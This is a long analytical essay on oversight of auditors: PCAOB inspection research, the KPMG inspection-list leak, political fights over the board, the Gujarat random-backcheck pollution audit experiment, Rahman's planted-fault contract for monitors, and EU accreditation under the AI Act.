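The better studies of the PCAOB's effects compare companies whose auditors came under inspection with similar companies whose auditors did not, or did so later. Simply comparing audits from before and after 2002 would prove little, because much else changed when the PCAOB arrived, including investors' attitudes after Enron.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) measures how strongly share prices react to earnings news. If investors trust a company's figures more, the same surprise should move its share price further. The paper compares the gap between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts with the abnormal return on its shares over the three days around the announcement. The sample is clients of large US auditors and a comparison group of foreign companies listed on US exchanges whose auditors were not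 covered by the first inspections.

After inspections began, the reaction of share prices to a given surprise rose by almost 20% relative to the comparison group. For example, a surprise that used to move a share price by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%. The difference became statistically significant once the PCAOB published the reports on its limited 2003 inspections, and grew after the full inspections of 2004.

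The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where a general reaction to Enron should have been strongest. It was even larger among companies exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls. Inspections of small firms began at different times over three years, so the researchers could compare US auditors inspected early with those inspected late, and they again found a significant increase.

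These results are about what investors believed. Power would point out that investors might be reassured by a ritual, and the study alone cannot rule that out. Two of its three authors had held research or advisory positions at the PCAOB, though the board did not fund the work.

More direct evidence about audits comes from abroad. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of every company registered with the SEC, wherever they are, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not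 differed significantly before the inspection program.

Governments that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that later affect auditing, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized experiment. Auditors who fear inspection might also add warnings in doubtful cases to protect themselves, without having looked any harder. That would not easily explain the drop in apparent earnings manipulation, although researchers can only estimate manipulation from patterns in the accounts.

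Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, studied foreign companies that are not subject to SEC or PCAOB rules but share an auditor with companies that are. The quality of their reporting improved after the PCAOB inspected the auditor. Because the PCAOB does not oversee these companies' audits, the improvement suggests that auditors did not limit their changes to the audits an inspector might review.

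Together, the three studies are fairly good evidence that public inspection worked better than peer review or no inspection. None compares audited accounts with the true state of a company, which researchers can rarely determine.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

An inspection works best if the firm can't predict which audits the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG learned in advance which ones they would be. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) is the main account. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, but the findings do not bind the individuals involved.

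In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%) were deficient, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG. He took confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2015. By then KPMG had locked most of the relevant working papers, and nobody appears to have changed any because of that list.

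KPMG received the next list early enough to revise its audit papers. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, had followed Sweet to KPMG. In March 2016 her friend Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the board and had just missed a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these companies, but its policy then allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Staff from its national office reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. A partner told colleagues that this was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

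KPMG's inspection results for 2016 were excellent. The inspectors made no comments on its auditing of banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area where they had often criticized the firm. They singled out two of the doctored audits as so good that they wanted to know why. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. The inspectors may have been stricter the second time, but the contrast shows how much an inspection depends on surprise.

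The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG, a firm it oversees. In early 2017 Wada passed on another list, of 47 companies, and Sweet warned some of the partners whose audits were on it. One of them suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation.

The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced a penalty that also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams. According to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024), KPMG's former vice chair for audit agreed to pay $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. The six people who faced criminal charges lost the right to practice before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licenses.

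Courts had vacated all six criminal convictions by March 2024. Four of the six defendants had pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, who had run audit quality at KPMG. A judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison, as Dolmetsch and Iacone reported in *Ex-KPMG partner gets a year and a day in prison*, and Wada to nine months. But federal fraud law protects property, and in another case an appeals court held that advance knowledge of a government agency's plans is not property. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved their case about the inspection lists. Middendorf's lawyer said his client had never committed a crime.

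In its earlier case against five of the individuals, *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), the SEC alleged that Holder sent confidential material to Sweet while seeking a job at KPMG, and that Wada sent Holder his résumé in January 2017, between his two leaks of that year. A KPMG partner had also asked Sweet which other PCAOB employees the firm should try to recruit. Hiring former inspectors is legal, and often sensible, since they know what good work looks like. But if an inspector's best next job is at one of the firms under inspection, those firms have influence over the inspector without offering a bribe or anything else improper.

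KPMG now locks its files within two business days of signing an opinion, and the PCAOB has tightened access to its data and set up an internal ethics line. These changes make the same misconduct harder to repeat, but inspectors can still go straight to jobs at firms they have inspected. A mandatory waiting period would do more, although it would also make good inspectors harder to recruit.

### Who may control the overseer

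The SEC's power over the board grew because of a lawsuit. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, sued with an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund, after the PCAOB inspected the firm and criticized it. They argued that the board had too much power for a body so far from the President's control. Under the 2002 Act, the SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct or neglect, and the case proceeded on the assumption that the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause.

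In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the board members' two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the President must be able to hold executive officers to account, and could not if he could neither remove board members nor decide whether the SEC should. Justice Breyer's dissent defended the protection, arguing in part that technical regulators need some distance from politics. The court struck down the limit on removal but left the board's powers unchanged. Since then, the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will.

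The ruling gave the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, a sure way to correct a bad board, but the SEC's majority can also use it to replace a good one. In 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, as Ho reported in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026).

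### The attempt to abolish the board

By then the PCAOB had narrowly survived an attempt to close it. In 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed moving its duties to the SEC within a year, and House Republicans put the plan into a large budget bill. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) records that the House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority. The Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions that are not really about the budget. *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), a letter to senators from academics and former board members, argued that the plan broke this rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed on June 19. The provision would then have needed 60 votes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in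 Senate* (2025). The Senate removed it, so the board survived without a Senate vote on whether auditors need an overseer.

In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, including a 52% cut in the chairperson's pay. Eight days later it appointed a new chairman and three other new members, keeping one member of the old board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026).

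The PCAOB's new board was considering deep cuts in inspection staff, according to a *Financial Times* report in May summarized in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In August it was planning to close the Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). The proposed 2027 budget, which still needed the SEC's approval in late November, is about 12% below the 2025 level.

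Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he said this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. It would also give firms some influence over which audits are inspected, although the PCAOB's procedures say firms cannot influence that choice. The board could limit this influence by continuing to select enough audits at random.

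### Better audits or a softer inspector

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections. The table shows the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
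| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. Kramer doubts that all four firms could have improved so much at once. He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, which makes luck a poor explanation. But inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk, so a change in how they chose could matter as much as a change in the audits or in the inspectors' strictness.

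Kramer also noticed that the four reports no longer carried the same date, as they had a year earlier. Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. Both the board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant came from EY, and Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from its case. He calls his explanation speculative, and there is some evidence against it. The rates were already falling under the old board, and Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings in 2025 had pointed to further improvement.

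Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would probably settle the matter, but the law makes the drafts confidential, so neither investors nor researchers can do it. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed and that Congress question the board and the SEC. PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists a staff update on the 2025 inspections, published in October, but a document from the body under suspicion can't replace an outside comparison.

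### Whether to keep it

Critics of the board object mainly to its cost and power. Atkins calls the fee a tax on public companies and broker-dealers, and says the SEC must guard against excessive burdens. The SEC already regulates financial reporting and can discipline auditors, so a separate board with its own managers involves some duplication. Critics have also called the board slow and secretive, and the KPMG affair supports the separate charge that it failed to protect its confidential information.

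Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill* reports that Williams argued nobody could simply "cut and paste" the board's work into the SEC. The board's inspectors are experienced, its funding comes from outside the annual federal budget, and it has carried out inspections in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions, often under agreements with local regulators. A move to the SEC could weaken any of these strengths.

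The research supports keeping public inspections, but it doesn't show that a separate board does them better than a division of the SEC would. Abolishing the board would remove a layer of oversight. Now, if the board makes a bad finding or drops a good one, the SEC can at least in principle correct it as an outsider. If the SEC ran the inspections itself, only Congress and the courts could correct its mistakes from outside, and neither regularly reads auditors' working papers.

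That argument is weaker than it was before 2010. The SEC can now dismiss the board's members at will, so the board is not very independent of it. The separate board still seems worth keeping, mainly for its inspectors and its funding. Letting a reviewer who answers to neither the board nor the SEC see the draft findings would probably help more than abolishing the board or restoring its old budget.

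## Random checks on auditors: an experiment in Gujarat and a contract for monitors

PCAOB inspectors read an auditor's files, so they seldom find out whether the company's accounts were true. Pollution auditors are easier to check, because someone else can measure the soot in the same factory chimney again a few days later. Four economists arranged such checks on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment is probably the best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful. A theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman describes a way to keep a monitor honest without repeating any of the monitor's work.

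### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

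New York's hiring law sets no qualifications for auditors, but Gujarat had many rules for them, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. GPCB could decertify auditors for false reports.

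Everyone involved agreed that the system worked badly. GPCB thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked a court to throw out the audit requirement, arguing that GPCB did nothing with the audits, but the court refused.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the samples. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had spent about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the area, cost around 40,000. In a separate report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses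 because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
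- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

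Auditors knew about the 20% chance of a backcheck, but not which visits the colleges would follow up. The researchers set no penalty for poor performance during the first year. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, whose auditors had no warning of possible checks, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups.

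### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of soot, dust and droplets in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, with 73% of all plants just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of the same plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

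The backchecks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law requires, or if officials had set the limit where most plants already were. Neither innocent explanation therefore accounts for the auditors' readings. The auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

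| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the 39% in the first row is still far above the 14% in the second.

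Of the 34 audit firms at work in the second year, 15 audited plants in both systems, and these firms reported more violations at their plants in the new one. This suggests that the new system didn't improve reporting just by attracting better auditors with good pay. It also makes it unlikely that auditors improved simply because they had more money, since a richer firm could have done better work in both systems.

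### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

This result is less solid than the one about reporting. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were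 also very dirty.

The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which fits the way GPCB punished violations. GPCB threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was up to one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. If GPCB had ignored violations, more truthful audits would probably not have made the rivers cleaner.

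The researchers also tested extra government inspections. They hired recently retired GPCB staff, who raised the number of inspections at a random half of plants from about two a year to four. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that these plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The estimates for audits and inspections are too imprecise to show that better audits work better than extra inspections, but they suggest that more inspections don't guarantee cleaner plants.

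In both systems, about 30% of plants filed no audit, although the penalty on paper was closure. Backchecks can't fix this because they only test reports that were filed. New York has the same problem with employers that post nothing.

### What bundling the reforms hides

The researchers introduced their changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from backchecks and how much from random assignment, the central fund or the higher fee.

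Each part probably depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no backchecks can keep the money, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing readings. If plants can still choose their auditor, they will look for one known for leniency, however often someone checks. And an auditor who is assigned at random but paid 15,000 rupees can't afford to take the samples.

Two pieces of indirect evidence help a little. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old one. The second piece comes from surprise visits to plants in the old system, where auditors who had recently had a client backchecked reported more accurately, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is the only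 result that separates the fear of a backcheck from the other reforms.

The package seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant, including spending on pollution control, and benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### The arithmetic of a 20% check

The researchers estimated that an auditor who invented readings saved about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel, sampling and laboratory work. Each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck, so an auditor who made up a single reading would probably get away with it. But a team with a full load of 15 plants made 45 visits a year. If the colleges picked visits independently, the chance that they followed up none of the 45 was 0.8 to the 45th power, or about 1 in 23,000, so an auditor who routinely made up readings had almost no chance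 of getting away with it.

Deterring a single faked visit is harder. Suppose the 26,000 rupees is spread evenly over three visits, so faking one saves about 8,700, and a backcheck exposes a fake 90% of the time. The auditor then pays the penalty for 18% of faked visits (0.2 × 0.9), so the penalty must exceed 8,700/0.18, or about 48,000 rupees, slightly more than the auditor's whole fee for the plant.

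The accuracy bonus wasn't nearly that large. Falling from the top pay category to the bottom cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per plant, less than the 26,000 saved by faking everything. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have cheated. Yet reporting had already improved in the first year, when the fee was flat. Duflo and colleagues think auditors feared losing their certification or their place in the new system. If so, they were responding partly to a penalty the experiment had never specified, and the improvement might not last if the penalty never came.

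Belief in the checks can also fade. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm more doubtful, and after enough of them it starts breaking the rules, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a regulator backchecks 20% of visits or only 2%. After ten visits without a backcheck, the auditor should believe there is about a 12% chance that the higher rate is correct, and about a 4% chance that the next visit will be checked, down from 11% at the start. A regulator could prevent this by publishing how many backchecks it has completed.

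Backchecks are also common in social research, where interviewers may be tempted to skip questions or whole interviews. IPA, a research organization, requires them for all its surveys to detect and discourage shortcuts.

### Who checked the backcheckers

Nobody systematically rechecked the colleges' work, but the colleges had less reason to cheat than the auditors. They were certified to audit a more polluting class of plants and could never audit the ones in the experiment, so they had no clients there to please. GPCB could not use their readings to punish a plant, which removed the plant's main motive for a bribe. The colleges also seem to have reported honestly, since their readings were widely scattered and did not bunch below the limit.

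However, the same colleges did most of the final pollution survey, so the study relies on their readings both to judge the auditors and to conclude that plants polluted less. An instrument that always read 10% low would have mattered little, because it would have affected both groups of plants. Favoritism could have distorted the results more, because college staff had been visiting plants in the new system for two years. If some of those plants had learned to influence them, the survey could show a reduction that never happened. There is no sign of this, but a different survey team would have ruled it out.

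Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that backcheckers would eventually collude with auditors. Paying auditors for accuracy makes collusion more tempting, because it rewards an auditor for matching the college's figure even if that figure is false, and the auditor and backchecker could agree on one by telephone. A second team could have rechecked a fifth of the backchecks by repeating only 4% of the auditors' visits.

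### What Gujarat adopted

On January 23, 2015, GPCB reformed its audit system based on the study, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which had helped fund the research. The new scheme assigns each plant an auditor at random, sets the fee in advance, and has academic experts recheck the work. According to J-PAL, software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

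J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* notes that the new rules include only part of what the researchers tested. Plants now pay the fixed cost of the audit, and neither J-PAL nor 3ie mentions a bonus for accuracy. A fee that a plant can't renegotiate may work almost as well as a central fund, and some payment schemes proposed for AI auditors have the same aim. But the experiment didn't test this version, so its 80% figure may not apply.

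India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Registered auditors will get their assignments at random and can lose their registration for misconduct, according to a summary by TaxTMI, a legal information site. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a designated agency that will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence will also require pooled payments and real sanctions for misreporting, and notes that almost one in five posts at the national pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025. Random assignment is the cheapest part of the Gujarat package because a computer can do it, whereas backchecks need people to visit the plants.

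### A monitor with something to find

A backcheck needs a second expert who can repeat the first one's work. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) considers a principal, such as an employer or regulator, who can't observe what the monitor sees and has no one else to look. An earlier version (Rahman 2010) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for nights without a mismatch, he will never report one, again without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

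Ann solves this by occasionally taking money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is unless he counts the money.

In Rahman's more general example, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. The principal usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Robinson earns his reward by correctly reporting whether Friday worked or shirked. Even if Robinson inspects only one day in ten, the principal can keep Friday working by paying Friday ten times the cost of his effort on the days when Robinson confirms that he worked.

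### A worked example

Suppose the principal plants a fault 5% of the time, and an inspection costs the monitor 1 and always finds a planted fault. The monitor earns 20 for catching a planted fault, loses about 1.05 for a false alarm, and gets nothing for reporting no fault.

| What the monitor does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Inspects and reports honestly | 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 0 |
| Stays idle and reports no fault | 0 |
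| Stays idle and always reports a fault | 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1.05 = 0 |

These are the minimum payments, and they leave the monitor indifferent between inspecting honestly, doing nothing and accusing everyone. If the reward were below 1/0.05, or 20, doing nothing would pay better than inspecting. If the penalty were below 1/0.95, or about 1.05, accusing everyone would pay better than inspecting. With a reward of 21 and a penalty of 1.20, the monitor gains an average of 0.05 by inspecting honestly, gains nothing by doing nothing and loses an average of 0.09 by accusing everyone.

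Rahman replaces the penalty for a false alarm with a reward of about 1.05 for a correct all-clear. The incentives are the same, but the monitor earns about 1 more per inspection. This version suits a principal who can't fine anyone.

The fewer faults the principal plants, the larger the reward for catching each one must be. The minimum reward is 100 if 1% of inspections contain a planted fault, and 10 if 10% do. The rewards cost an average of 1 per inspection whatever the rate, but a principal with a limited budget may not be able to promise a very large one. If the most it can pay is 50, it has to plant faults at least 2% of the time.

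If a careful inspection finds only 80% of planted faults, the minimum reward rises to 1/(0.05 × 0.8), or 25, and the minimum penalty to about 1.32. Under this contract, an honest monitor who reports a real fault would also have to pay the penalty for a false alarm. This doesn't arise in Rahman's example, where Friday shirks only when told to, but in practice the principal should investigate any reported fault it didn't plant before treating the report as a false alarm.

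### Why there is no second monitor

The principal doesn't need anyone to inspect Friday again, because it told Friday what to do and only has to compare Robinson's report with that instruction. This is a form of grounding, since the chain of checks ends in a fact that the principal created.

Rahman also proves a more general result about monitors who take shortcuts. If a shortcut changes the pattern of reports under some set of instructions to the workers, the principal can use payments to make it unprofitable. If it never changes the pattern, whatever the workers do, it must detect their shirking as well as a proper inspection would, so the principal has no reason to object. The monitor might then take a shortcut within the shortcut, and so on, but the same reasoning applies each time, and if the number of possible actions is finite, the sequence must end. Premise 3 of the regress argument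 therefore fails, because the only doubt left about the monitor concerns behavior that makes no difference.

The principal can come very close to having everyone work all the time, but can't fully achieve it. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know what to report without looking, so he would stop inspecting, and Friday could then safely shirk. The principal therefore always has to plant some faults, and loses the work that Friday doesn't do as a result. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss with a harmless signal, such as asking Friday to change the color of his socks, but Robinson might then learn to look only at the socks.

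### What the contract assumes

The principal has to keep its promises, but a dishonest one could deny having planted anything when Robinson claims his 20. Rahman assumes that the instructions can be verified, which a sealed record made in advance could make possible. He also describes an arrangement with a second worker, Saturday, in which Robinson and the workers make all the payments to one another. The principal then neither gains nor loses from any report, so it has no motive to lie and nobody needs to monitor it.

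The instructions also have to stay secret from the monitor. A surprise check quickly loses its value once someone leaks the timing, as happened when KPMG got advance copies of the inspection lists.

Collusion is the hardest problem. Friday knows whether he is shirking on instructions, and if he tells Robinson, Robinson can collect every reward without inspecting anything. Rahman acknowledges this weakness and shows that the principal can adjust the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but can't stop Robinson from buying the secret. A second worker would help here too. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic. In his model, guardians have no ethical motives, and any two neighbors in the chain can strike a corrupt bargain to avoid a punishment. If rewards and punishments are also limited in size, he concludes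 that "no one" will guard the guardians, because monitoring is impossible.

Finally, the faults have to be safe to plant. Airport security meets this condition because managers can superimpose the image of a bomb on an X-ray screen without endangering anyone. Rahman's other examples include police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see if they would hand them in, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which mixed images of known quality with those its workers were judging. Some procedures for settling disputes about computations use deliberate errors in the same way. Asking a dye factory to pour extra waste into a river to test the auditor would be indefensible.

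### Repeating the work or planting the answer

Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's contract and explain that Gujarat didn't need planted faults because pollution already varies unpredictably, so an auditor can't guess what a backcheck will show. Both designs end the chain of oversight with one shallow check on the monitor, which comes at a time the monitor can't predict and is costly to fail.

The main difference is that a backcheck requires a second expert and a planted fault doesn't. But a planted fault only tests for problems the principal thought of, so it can't reveal a blind spot that the principal and the monitor share. A backcheck can find problems nobody expected, though the colleges in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors, so they were good at exposing invented readings but would have been poor at exposing a bad method.

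The evidence for the two is also very different. Rahman proves that his contract works if people respond to payments as his model assumes. His real examples show that organizations plant faults, but not how much this improves their monitors' performance. The Gujarat experiment measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution, but it tested several reforms together and lasted only two years.

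A regulator could combine them. The weak point in Gujarat was that nobody checked the colleges, and planting a fault for a laboratory is safe and cheap. GPCB could mix a few water samples of known concentration in with the real ones and compare the colleges' results with the known values. This would expose a laboratory that made up its results, but not a team that filled its bottles from the wrong pipe.

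## Europe's accreditation chain and the AI Act

The European Union relies more on credentials than on repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, where a second team measured the same chimneys as the auditors. A certifier examines a product, a public body vouches for the certifier, and public bodies in different countries vouch for one another. The EU built this chain for goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and its 2024 AI Act extends it to some AI systems. In the chain's best-known failure, a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a valid certificate.

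### From the AI provider to the Commission

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step EU law calls a conformity assessment. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated. Most notified bodies are private companies. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body.

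*Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains where the name "notified body" comes from. A national notifying authority checks the certifier, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it has designated it. The certifier can support its application with a certificate from its national accreditation body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes accreditation as the preferred way to prove competence. All four writers work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

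| Who is under examination | Who does the checking | What the checker looks at |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Notified body | The system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management |
| Notified body | National accreditation body | Competence, impartiality and procedures |
| Notified body | Notifying authority | Whether it meets the AI Act's requirements |
| National accreditation body | Accreditation bodies of other countries, and its own government | Competence, impartiality and procedures |
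| Notifying authority's decision | The Commission and other member states | Whether to object to the designation |

A certifier can skip accreditation and send the notifying authority other evidence of its competence. The Commission and other member states then have two months to object, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. If the certifier is accredited, they have only two weeks, which leaves little time to check more than the accreditation certificate. A member state can also let its accreditation body do the notifying authority's assessments, which merges two of the layers in the table.

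### Standards for certifiers and accreditors

Accreditation bodies judge certifiers against the ISO/IEC 17000 series of international standards. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, meaning the way an organization assigns responsibilities, controls its work and corrects mistakes. Both require qualified staff, protection against conflicts of interest, consistent procedures and a way to handle complaints. ISO/IEC 17011 sets similar requirements for the accreditation bodies.

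ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers that audit companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organization should manage the AI it develops or uses. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, adding requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. These requirements should make it harder for a general-purpose certifier to sell AI certificates when its staff have taken only a short course.

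An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary and can't replace the AI Act's assessment. It covers how an organization is managed, and a well-managed organization can still build a bad model. Jacobs and colleagues say that a certifier accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 isn't competent to assess technical systems. The European network of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, because the certifier has to examine technical documentation as well as management. The recommendation isn't binding.

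### A ring of accreditation bodies

Digital Magazin's *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* describes how accreditation bodies are peer-reviewed through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation (EA). Every few years, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies visits each body, reads its files and watches its assessors at work. If the body passes, authorities across the EU must treat its accreditations as equivalent to those of their own accreditation body. EA belongs to a worldwide accreditation network, where peers from other regions evaluate it.

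This is a larger version of the ring of guards that Hurwicz described. Governments also have to monitor their own accreditation bodies, and the Commission oversees how the peer evaluation works, but neither normally repeats the technical evaluation, so in practice other accreditors make the final judgment on whether an accreditor is competent.

A ring has some strengths. The evaluators know the job, so they can recognize an assessor who asks the wrong questions. They can also confirm that accreditation means roughly the same in Portugal as in Poland. And they have a reason to be strict, since a certificate issued under another country's lax accreditation is also valid in their own.

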